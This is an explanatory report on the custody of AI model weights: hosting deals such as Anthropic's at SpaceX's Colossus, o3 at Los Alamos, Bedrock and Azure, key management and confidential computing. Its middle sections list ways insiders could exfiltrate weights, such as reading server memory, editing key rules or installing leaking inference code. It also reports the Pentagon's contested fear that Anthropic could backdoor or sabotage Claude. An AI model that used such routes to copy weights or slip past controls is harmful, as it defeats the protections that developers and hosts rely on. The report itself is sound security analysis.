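In May 2026 Anthropic became a tenant of SpaceX, which owns one of its competitors. SpaceX had acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February, along with xAI's Colossus data centres.

The early reports covered one site. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) described a deal, on undisclosed terms, for more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the deal covered the site's entire capacity, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors, and xAI would keep using the separate Colossus 2. Under that plan, Anthropic and xAI would at least have used different data centres.

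That separation lasted about two weeks. On 20 May, SpaceX published its first stock market filing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it described the agreements as covering both Colossus and Colossus II, and mentioned that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. The early reports were correct at the time, because the expansion to the second site came later, according to a post by Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, cited in Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*.

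SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, gives the fullest description. Anthropic gets about 325,000 NVIDIA processors and "exabyte-scale storage". An exabyte is a million terabytes, so storage would not limit how many copies of a model Anthropic could keep there. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

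The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filings with the one Anthropic made public in October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should be in December. Its total spending could reach $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The 90-day clause remains, but neither company can use it until fixed periods end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. SpaceX will therefore probably be Anthropic's host until at least April 2027.

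Neither company has named the models that run at Colossus, so SpaceX's custody of Claude's weights is an inference, though a strong one. CNA's *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to its massive AI supercomputer* reported SpaceX's statement that Anthropic planned to use the capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The simplest way to do that is to run Claude on the machines, which puts its weights in their memory. Anthropic could instead have moved training or research to Colossus to free up processors elsewhere for subscribers. Training also puts weights in memory, though they might belong to an unreleased model. Whatever the use, at least some of the 325,000 AI processors would probably hold Anthropic's weights.

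If Anthropic used all of the June capacity to serve one model in groups of 16 processors, as Kimi K2 can require, about 20,000 plaintext copies would be in memory at once. The true number is probably lower, but it is unknown because Anthropic has not published Claude's size or how it divides the machines between tasks.

#### Who runs the machines

In the June filing, SpaceX wrote that it would "own and operate" its data-centre clusters, including both Colossus sites. SpaceX therefore owns the servers and, in general, operates them. However, the phrase comes from a description of SpaceX's whole AI business, and the filing's summary of the Anthropic agreements does not specify who administers the machines that Anthropic rents. IDC (2026), a market research firm, listed "operations" among the things Anthropic gets from SpaceX. This suggests that SpaceX administers them, but "operations" could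 mean anything from replacing fans to managing the software.

SpaceX has physical custody on any reasonable reading, because it controls the sites and owns the drives. The missing detail is who manages the servers' software, which affects how hard it would be for a dishonest SpaceX employee to reach the weights. If SpaceX's administrators manage it, one of them might be able to copy the servers' memory remotely. If Anthropic manages it and SpaceX only looks after the hardware, the employee would probably have to physically tamper with the equipment.

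SpaceX gets no legal right to the models. Under the agreements, Anthropic keeps ownership of and intellectual property rights in its content, AI models and related data. This puts SpaceX in nearly the opposite position to Ashby, the hypothetical investor who has a contract but no copy.

A competitor is arguably the worst possible host, since xAI has the processors and engineers to use stolen weights and an obvious commercial reason to want them. SpaceX also has strong reasons not to take them. Its third-quarter report, as Cape Fear Advisors noted, attributes 34.5 percent of revenue to a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Taking the weights would put at risk about $5 billion a quarter, expose SpaceX to a trade secrets lawsuit and jeopardize its prospects of renting to anyone else. SpaceX's management is therefore unlikely to take the weights. These reasons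 do much less to stop an employee who wants to sell a copy or an intruder who has broken into SpaceX's systems, and Anthropic would face both risks with any host.

#### Leaving Colossus

The 90-day notice period gives Anthropic time to move its work elsewhere. Anthropic wouldn't lose the weights, as it certainly has other copies, but removing them from Colossus would take more care because SpaceX would keep the drives. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked about the agreements, SpaceX replied that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Another AI company, or xAI, might therefore use those drives next.

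If Anthropic encrypted everything it stored, it could make the files unreadable by destroying the keys. It would need to overwrite any unencrypted files or ask SpaceX to destroy the drive. The companies have not disclosed how they have arranged this.

SpaceX may also be a host for Google. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reported that SpaceX has a similar data-centre deal with Google, but renting processors does not by itself show that Google put Gemini on them. Anthropic's other suppliers are also plausible hosts, but their contracts alone do not establish that they have copies today. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed planned spending of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion to rent NVIDIA chips from the smaller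 companies Nscale and Lambda. These are promises to spend over many years, and some of the machines may not exist yet.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The evidence that Los Alamos National Laboratory stores a copy is unusually good. When the laboratory announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, Venado was already on a classified network. American classified networks are separate from the public internet, so Venado could not forward prompts to OpenAI's data centres, and the weights had to be on site.

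The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, published almost the same announcement (NNSA, 2025) but referred to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models" instead of o3. The laboratory's version is more specific and comes from the organisation that runs the machine. The difference doesn't affect a count of organisations, since both versions report an OpenAI model on Venado.

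The layers of custody here are mostly public. The US Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, owns the site. Triad National Security, a contractor, manages Los Alamos National Laboratory for NNSA, according to the laboratory's website, so the people who look after Venado probably work for Triad. One could name the government, the laboratory or Triad as the host, but listing all three would count the same custody three times, because there is one machine under one chain of command.

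Researchers at two other laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado. They can presumably send prompts to o3 from their own offices, which doesn't require a copy of the weights there. Los Alamos National Laboratory also reported that staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". Ordinary query access would be enough for most of these, and it does not add sites that store the weights.

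Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) had announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. It did not explain Microsoft's role. Microsoft might have supplied software or helped install the model, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it controls a machine at Los Alamos.

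OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on safety with its security-cleared researchers. This gives the company some influence over how the laboratory uses the model. But on an isolated network, it cannot monitor requests or close accounts from its own offices the way it can on its commercial service.

Isolation also makes the copy harder to steal from outside, because an intruder on the internet has no direct route to Venado. The main threats are therefore people with authorised access and whoever handles the drives. Los Alamos has long experience of guarding against both, having kept nuclear weapons secrets since the 1940s. OpenAI has probably given up some control over this copy in exchange for better protection against remote theft.

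The announcement is more than a year old. OpenAI has since released considerably more capable models, and o3 would not count as a frontier model today. Los Alamos National Laboratory may have replaced it with a newer one, which would have required another delivery of weights because nobody can update an isolated machine over the internet. The laboratory said in 2025 that it expected to have more computing resources for AI as its work with NVIDIA and OpenAI grew. It also planned to add a second AI machine, for basic science, in 2026. Neither statement shows which models the laboratory has now.

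After o3 was replaced, its files could remain on Venado's storage or in a backup until the laboratory's staff erased them. OpenAI would probably not get the drives back, because classified sites generally destroy used storage media. The company would have to rely on the laboratory's assurance that the copy was gone, or send someone with a clearance to watch its destruction.

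## Operational access: who can decrypt and run the model

Whether a company can have a model's weights decrypted and run depends on a few accounts, rules and machines, and on the people who administer them.

### What happens when a model server starts

Suppose Tamarind, the fictional developer, runs its newest model on servers rented from a cloud company. When demand rises, Tamarind's scaling program orders another server, which goes through five steps without anyone typing a password.

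1. It starts up under a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.
2. It fetches the encrypted weights from storage, along with the data key that unlocks them. The data key is itself encrypted.
3. It sends the encrypted data key to the key management service and asks the service to decrypt it.
4. The service checks whether its rules allow that account to make that request. If they do, it decrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service, sends the data key back and logs the request.
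5. The server decrypts the weights with the data key and loads them into its processors' memory.

Engineers call this envelope encryption. The key service doesn't have to handle a terabyte of weights, and one set of rules governs every server's access. If Tamarind removes the service account from those rules, no server that starts afterwards can load the model. Servers that are already running still have the plaintext weights in memory, so Tamarind has to shut them down separately. A thief who recorded the data key while a server was using it could still decrypt stolen copies of the file encrypted with that key.

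For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of Amazon Bedrock fine-tune a model and encrypt the result with a key that they manage. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, each key has one policy, which lists who may use it and for what. A customer can let one group of staff create and run encrypted models and let another group only run them. AWS also recommends limiting the key to requests made through Bedrock, so staff who can have a model decrypted there can't use the key for anything else. Customers can track the requests in a log. If they withdraw Bedrock's permission, Bedrock can no longer access the model.

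The customer can use its key to stop AWS from decrypting the fine-tuned model, but AWS still stores and runs the model, so the customer has no file to run elsewhere. Customers who don't choose their own key get one that AWS owns, and they can't view it or audit its use. Customer keys protect only fine-tuned versions, not the original models that developers such as Anthropic deliver to AWS.

### The administrators behind each step

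Because a program asks for the key, the people who matter most are those who can change the program, its account or the rules.

| Step | What carries it out | Who administers it | What a dishonest administrator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the key | Service account | Account administrators | Give another machine the same permissions |
| Approving the request | Key management service | Key administrators | Add their own account to the rules |
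| Decrypting the weights | Serving machine | System administrators | Log in and read the memory |
| Running the model | Inference program | Release engineers | Install a version that sends the weights elsewhere |

These administrators may work for different companies. Tamarind's staff write the rules for Tamarind's key, but the cloud company's staff maintain the service that enforces them. If Tamarind ran the key service in its own building, every server would have to request the key from Tamarind when starting up, and Tamarind could refuse. The cloud company's system administrators might still be able to reach the plaintext weights on a running server.

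Careful companies don't let anyone who edits the rules for using the decryption keys also log in to the servers, and they require a second person to approve each rule change. A thief would then need two dishonest insiders or two stolen accounts.

An organisation can have operational access even if none of its employees has it alone. If a partner needs two managers' signatures to decrypt Tamarind's weights, and both managers work for the partner, the partner has operational access. If one signature has to come from Tamarind, the partner doesn't.

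### Running a model without being able to copy it

Operational access comes in three grades. With fixed-service access, an organisation's staff can start, stop and use the model, but only through a program they can't alter. With own-code access, they can load their own program next to the weights, which lets them remove filters, fine-tune the model or record its internal computations. With export access, they can write the plaintext weights wherever they choose.

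Suppose Tamarind finally delivers its model to Ashby, the investor, as a sealed system on Ashby's servers. Ashby's operators can restart the system and decide which of Ashby's products use it. The system runs a program that takes in text and returns text, and has no command for saving the weights to a file. The operators have no login on the machine, and the key service releases the data key only after checking that the machine is running that exact program. The operators can therefore use the model as much as they like without obtaining a copy of the weights, even though the decrypted weights are in memory on Ashby's servers.

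Ashby has more than query access, because it decides when the model runs and for whom, and Tamarind can't close its account. But it has less than export access as long as nobody at Ashby can replace the program or rewrite the key rules. If Ashby's administrators can do either, Ashby as an organisation has export access, even though its night-shift staff don't.

Anyone with own-code access usually has export access too. A program has to read the weights to compute with them, and a program that can read them can normally also copy them to a disk or send them over a network. RAND's proposal to let researchers run their own code inside a system with a tiny total output is an attempt to allow own-code access without export access. Where no such limit exists, it is safer to assume that anyone who can run their own code on the weights can take them.

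Cloud companies already sell some of the tools for this separation. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of AWS's goals was to let customers load weights into hardware without exposing them to the customers' own users and software. At the time, customers could configure a server to shut out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a given server was configured that way. In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced a feature that lets them check.

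### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, the Bedrock team owns and operates the "Model Deployment Accounts" that hold developers' models, and the developers have no access to these accounts. Each account is a walled-off set of machines, storage and permissions, and there is one per developer in each region where Bedrock is available.

After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the deployment account. In programming, a deep copy duplicates everything instead of linking back to the original, so the version in the account should keep working even if the developer deletes its own. AWS mentions only software when describing the copy, but the weights must be in the account too, because inference needs them and AWS's engineering post *Exploring the zero operator access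 design of Mantle* says that inference takes place only within the Bedrock-owned account.

AWS therefore has operational access to Claude as well as physical custody of it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* names AWS as the operator of Claude on Bedrock in its comparison table and describes Bedrock as running entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls. Contracts may restrict what AWS does with the model, but AWS can run it without anyone at Anthropic logging in to start a server.

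AWS as an organisation probably has more than fixed-service access. It built Mantle, the inference engine it introduced in 2025, and Anthropic lists a Mantle address for the current version of Claude on Bedrock. If AWS writes and updates some of the software that handles the weights, it has own-code access in practice and could presumably approve an update that exported them. AWS has not said whether other controls would prevent this.

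#### What AWS's own staff can do

It is much less clear which people at AWS could reach the weights. For Bedrock in general, AWS wrote that each operator can access only the systems needed for an assigned task, and only while the task lasts. For Mantle, it went further and removed any way to sign in to the underlying machines, so AWS engineers shouldn't be able to open a session on them. The usual remote login tools aren't installed, and software updates need a verified signature before they can go live.

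However, these promises cover customers' data, meaning prompts and the model's answers. AWS did not specify who can sign an update, who writes the rules for the keys, or who handles the weights between delivery and arrival in Mantle. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the company's chief information security officer, credited Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but did not explain how the protection works.

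AWS's general server protections may protect Claude's weights from the rest of AWS, but they can't protect them from the Bedrock team. AWS states that no AWS operator has any mechanism for getting into a server built on its Nitro system, the design behind its modern rented machines. When a company rents such a server, this keeps AWS's staff away from the company's data. But on Bedrock, the account that rents the server belongs to the Bedrock team.

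AWS calls its design "zero operator access" but makes exceptions for prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, except traffic from some eligible customers, and its staff may review what the automatic filters flag. Reading flagged conversations doesn't give reviewers access to the weights, but the policy is further evidence that AWS runs the service, since the reviewers work for AWS and not for Anthropic.

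The same page has rules for OpenAI's closed models, so Bedrock offers those too. AWS says it uses its deployment accounts for every developer's models and makes no exception for OpenAI, so it probably has operational access to some of OpenAI's models as well. This is an inference from a general rule, whereas Anthropic itself has named AWS as the operator for Claude.

### OpenAI's models on Azure

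Microsoft appears to play a similar role for OpenAI's models on Azure. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that Microsoft runs inference for those models, unlike in its arrangement with Anthropic. This fits Microsoft's description of the models that Azure customers can use through a shared, ready-made service. Microsoft says that an Azure service "hosts and manages" the model, and that Microsoft provides the infrastructure and processes the prompts.

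Microsoft's text is weaker evidence than AWS's page on deployment accounts because it covers a whole catalogue of models and doesn't name OpenAI's. It also leaves open whether OpenAI's engineers can log in to the servers, which AWS rules out for model developers on Bedrock. Still, Microsoft must be able to have the weights decrypted to run inference, so it has at least fixed-service access to the OpenAI models it sells. Its licence to OpenAI's weights and code makes own-code access plausible, but doesn't show which Microsoft teams, if any, can change the inference program or export the weights.

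OpenAI has also long rented Azure servers for its own services. Microsoft could therefore host, in one data centre, some copies of a model that it operates itself and others that OpenAI operates.

### Claude on Azure and on AWS, with Anthropic as the operator

A customer can also buy Claude through Microsoft or Amazon without either company running it.

Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where customers choose and use AI models. Until June 2026, it offered Claude only as a preview. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* described the arrangement as a commercial integration for billing and access. The models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft billed customers and passed on their requests, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

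When the preview ended, Microsoft announced a second option for customers, in which Claude would run in Azure on NVIDIA processors and Anthropic would operate it. According to Tech Wire Asia's (2026) summary of Microsoft's documentation, Azure's infrastructure receives the requests and runs the model, while Anthropic remains the seller and operator. Microsoft therefore gained physical custody of some of Claude's weights that summer, but the arrangement it documents does not give it operational access. This puts Microsoft in much the same position as SpaceX, whose data centres Anthropic also rents.

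The Azure-hosted option covers only some Claude models, all of them Opus, Sonnet or Haiku. A later version of Anthropic's Foundry page lists 18 models, of which seven are available in both forms. The Fable and Mythos models run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Microsoft doesn't need a copy to sell them. This doesn't prove that Microsoft has none, because "Anthropic infrastructure" describes who manages the machines, not where they are. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity, and some of those machines could be in a Microsoft building.

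Claude Platform on AWS is the alternative to Bedrock on Amazon's cloud. AWS launched it on 11 May 2026 and described it as a service that Anthropic operates, with customers' data processed outside AWS's security boundary (AWS, 2026). AWS checks customers' identities and bills them. Anthropic warns customers that it may send their requests to its "primary cloud" and that parts of the service may move without notice. Like "Anthropic infrastructure", the term "security boundary" refers to who controls the systems, so processing outside it could take place on servers that Anthropic rents from Amazon or on another company's servers.

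A bank could therefore use the same Claude model through either service and pay Amazon in both cases, but AWS's staff would run one service and Anthropic's staff would run the other.

| Service | Who operates the model | Where it runs | What the service implies about the cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Custody and operational access |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Machines that Anthropic manages, possibly outside AWS | Neither |
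| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure | Custody |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Machines that Anthropic manages | Neither |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Azure | Custody and operational access |

The last column covers only what a company needs to provide that service. AWS has custody of Claude and can run it because of Bedrock, regardless of its role in Claude Platform.

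The word "operates" also doesn't establish who could decrypt the weights. In these documents it means that a company's staff run the service. It usually appears beside "data processor", a legal term for a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf, which doesn't establish who could decrypt the weights either. Anthropic operates Claude on Azure, but Microsoft owns the machines there and, like other hosts, might be able to read their memory. It would be reasonable to list Microsoft as a host of Claude without documented operational access, but not as a company shown to be locked out.

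### When the developer can't reach its own model

Anthropic legally owns its model on Bedrock but has no operational access to the copies there, so it can't log in to them, stop them or repair them. It still has its own copies. If Anthropic finds a flaw, it can deliver a new version, but AWS has to install it.

This works well enough when the two companies cooperate. In mid-2026, Herzog announced that Claude Fable 5 would return to Bedrock the next day with stronger protections against misuse, which AWS's testers had helped Anthropic improve. This would work less well if the partner wanted to keep using the old version. A developer with no access to the machines could sue or withhold future models, but it couldn't switch off the old one.

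A developer can also be unable to monitor what happens to the copy. Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's logs, so it would depend on AWS to detect and report a theft from a deployment account.

#### The dispute over Claude on classified systems

Anthropic's lawsuits against the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, brought this kind of lost access before the courts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the company had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He refused to drop the company's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and, among other accusations, said the company might tamper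 with its models during a war.

AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a March court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who wrote that "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", to alter its functions or to shut off access. Ramasamy also denied that Claude had any backdoor or remote kill switch and stated that Anthropic's staff can't log in to the Pentagon's systems, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company repeated the argument to a federal appeals court in April, saying that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

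Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is technically plausible. If a server had to request a key from Anthropic's offices each time it started, Anthropic would have a kill switch, because it could refuse the next request. A server on an isolated network can't contact those offices, so the key service has to be on that network too, and whoever administers it decides whether the model can start.

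The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic had admitted building restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks.

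This is compatible with Ramasamy's statement, because Ramasamy was describing copies already running on military systems, whereas Anthropic settles a model's design before delivery. Restrictions that come from training are part of the weights, so a developer can shape what a model will do on a machine the developer can never access. It could also build new restrictions into the next version. The Pentagon can protect itself against that by testing the new version and, if it dislikes the result, continuing to run the old one.

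Other judges thought the fear of sabotage was poorly supported or legally irrelevant. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. In a separate case in August, District Judge Rita Lin had found that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". That ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision.

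None of these statements identifies who has operational access to Claude on the classified networks. Anthropic's filings rule out only Anthropic, so the department's own staff might run the servers, or a contractor or cloud company might run them for it. The filings also don't establish which grade of access the operator has. An operator with only a sealed service could not fine-tune Claude to remove the restrictions in its weights.

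The Department of Defense began removing Claude from its work earlier in 2026, and the September ruling allows the removal to continue. Ending use of a model doesn't necessarily delete its weights, and Anthropic, like OpenAI at Los Alamos, would have to rely on the host's assurance that the weights had been deleted.

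## Encryption and attestation: keeping the host from reading the weights

Confidential computing is meant to let a host run a model without being able to read its weights. The processor isolates the data it is working on and signs a record, called an attestation, of the software it is running. The developer checks the attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. If everything works, the developer can rent machines from a company it doesn't fully trust, because the company has physical custody of the weights but can't copy them in usable form.

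### Why encrypted disks and cables aren't enough

Encrypting the weights on disk and in transit does not protect them once a server has loaded the model, because the processors compute with plaintext. On an ordinary AI server, the plaintext passes through main memory and the link to the AI processors, then stays in those processors' memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who might read it there: the host's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access.

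Confidential computing closes most of these routes with features built into the chips. These features create an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the host's software can't read. In the set-up that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's TDX technology isolates a whole virtual machine on the main processor. An NVIDIA feature extends the isolation to the AI processors and encrypts the traffic between them. NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The newer Rubin generation extends it to a whole rack of connected processors, according to VentureBeat.

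The weights are still in plaintext inside the isolated environment, so the developer has to deliver the decryption key there without the host seeing the key.

### How the key reaches the isolated environment

Suppose Brandt, the storage firm that keeps an encrypted backup of Tamarind's weights, buys AI servers and offers to run the model too. Tamarind wants to use Brandt's processors without letting Brandt's staff read the weights. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this takes five steps, each of which depends on someone's honesty or competence.

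1. The encrypted weights arrive. Brandt copies the file to the server like any other file. Tamarind relies on its own staff to have encrypted the weights properly and left no plaintext copy behind, but it doesn't need to trust Brandt to keep the file secret.
2. The processor signs a measurement. The server starts an isolated environment, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside it. Even a tiny change to the program produces a different fingerprint. The hardware signs the result, together with a new public key that the environment has just created. Tamarind has to trust the chip makers to have built the isolation correctly and kept their signing keys secret.
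3. The key holder checks the measurement. Tamarind's key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. It should also refuse any machine whose debugging features are on, since an operator could use them to watch the program at work. This step is only as trustworthy as the people who run the key service and edit the list.
4. The key enters the isolated environment. The service encrypts the data key with the environment's public key and sends it across Brandt's network. Brandt can intercept the message but can't open it, provided the cryptography is sound and nobody made a mistake in implementing it.
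5. The model runs. The program decrypts the weights and loads them into the AI processors, which provide attestation of their own. Tamarind now depends on the program not to leak the weights, and on the hardware to keep Brandt out for as long as the model is running.

Until the third step succeeds, Brandt has only what Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls an inert package. After the fifth, Brandt's administrators can still switch the server off, but they can't read its memory.

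A valid measurement proves which program is running, but not that it is safe. If Tamarind approved a program with a command for exporting weights, that program would pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a simple program that only loads and runs models, with source code that everyone involved can inspect. It should contain no secrets and work with many models, so that it rarely has to change.

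Tamarind also has to know that the compiled program matches the source code. If Brandt compiled it alone, Brandt could have added code that isn't in the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which both companies compile the same code and check that the results are identical. Tamarind must also remove old versions from the approved list. If a version with a known flaw stays on the list, a dishonest host could start it and still receive the key.

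#### Where to put the key service

A key service run by the host is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud company could bypass the rules on its own key service and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, which keeps it out of the host's control, but the developer must then build a secure service and connect it to the host's network.

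The third option is to put the key service inside the isolated environment, where it generates a key that never leaves. This is hard to engineer, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two strictest security levels effectively require this setup. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights.

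### Protecting users' data and protecting weights

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic treat the secrecy of users' data and of model weights as separate goals. Both goals rely on the same hardware, but the secrets belong to different parties.

| | Users' data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the secret | The customer | The developer |
| Who should be unable to read it | The developer and the host | The host and the customer |
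| Who needs to check the machine | The customer | The developer |
| How long the machine needs it | Usually one request or conversation | As long as the model is loaded |

A service can protect the weights without protecting customers' prompts, or the reverse. If Brandt's ordinary web server decrypts each prompt before passing it to the isolated environment, Brandt can read every prompt but still can't read the weights. If customers instead encrypt their prompts so that only the isolated environment can decrypt them, but Tamarind carelessly leaves a plaintext copy of the weights on Brandt's disks, Brandt can read the weights even though the prompts are protected.

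Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published alongside the paper, describes a system the company was developing for its own use. A small trusted program, the loader, runs on a separate virtual machine. Only the loader can decrypt the weights, and it never releases them, so the rest of the inference software can change often without endangering them. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

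Weights are easier to protect than prompts in this design because only the inference server handles the weights. Prompts also have to be in plaintext on the server that receives customers' requests and turns them into tokens.

However, the system wasn't yet designed to shut out a dishonest host. Anthropic wrote that the technology for sharing encrypted memory between a server's main processor and its AI processors was not well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. A provider that controls the hypervisor could read the loader's memory. At that stage, the design protected the weights better against intruders in Anthropic's systems or a dishonest Anthropic engineer than against the provider.

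Anthropic said the work was early and it was too soon to forecast specific features. It was considering letting outside parties check the code and run independent key services. It might also make the loader reject any request not signed by a safety filter, which would give the developer some control over how a partner uses the model.

### The cost in speed

A developer that serves millions of customers will be reluctant to use protection that makes its processors much slower. In recent tests, the loss of output ranged from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on the software.

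| Test | Processors | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B on standard software, Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on modified software, Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | About 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on modified software, Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| The same model and software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
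| Training, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla. They report speed gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed. The first piece of an answer also took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar machines to start by reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity.

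Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on a Blackwell B200 server with the protection on and off. The AI processors did their arithmetic about as fast either way, but communication with the main processor caused delays. Each instruction from the main processor to an AI processor took at least 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sends hundreds of instructions for each token slows down badly. Bundling the instructions removes most of that delay. The standard software also made the AI processor wait while each new token travelled back to the main processor, and moving that transfer into the background removed most of the remaining slowdown.

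Traffic between AI processors is harder to speed up because the hardware has to encrypt all of it, which is why the MiniMax model lost less on four processors than on eight. The loss also shrinks as answers get longer. With a 1,024-token prompt, it was about 14 percent for 256-token answers and about 1 percent for 2,048-token answers, because processing the prompt requires a burst of traffic, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

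Loading the weights takes much longer with protection. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second into one protected processor, against 51.6 without it. If eight processors loaded a 1-terabyte model in parallel at those speeds, it would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

Tamarind serves its model from 400 groups of processors. At a 3 percent loss of throughput, it would need about 12 more groups to handle the same traffic. At 35 percent, it would need about 215 more, which might well decide the matter.

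The best results come from vendors. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they tested speed without auditing whether the protection holds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* similarly claims 98 percent of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid also tested on only one server. The protection blocks the usual method of moving data directly between AI processors in different servers, so a model spread over several servers could lose more speed, which could be important for the largest frontier models.

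### Apple's models in Google's data centres

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a prominent recent example of a company using these methods on another company's machines. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system beyond its own chips to Google Cloud, where it runs the model AFM Cloud Pro.

Google houses and maintains the machines, but a customer's iPhone will trust a server only if the server can prove that it is running software Apple has cryptographically approved. This proof relies on Intel's main processors, NVIDIA's AI processors and Google's Titan chip, which checks how a machine starts up.

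Apple added several protections to ordinary confidential computing. For any component that someone could misuse to extract users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature all the other checks rely on. A thief who stole one supplier's signing keys therefore could not forge the full attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, so nobody can quietly add or substitute one.

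Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and tries to shut it out. Apple does not rely on isolation alone to stop attacks by someone with privileged access, so it also inspects that software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host's software that outsiders can examine. Apple also promised to publish the compiled programs and give security researchers access to working machines. Not all of these measures were in place at the start, as Apple wrote in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

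#### What the promises imply for weights

Apple's promises cover users' data but not the model's weights. According to HotHardware's *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud To Power Next-Gen Siri*, they mean that nobody can look at the data, including Google, NVIDIA and Apple itself.

While the model is answering a request, the prompt and the weights are in the same processors' memory. A barrier that stops Google's administrators from reading the prompt there almost certainly stops them from reading the weights too.

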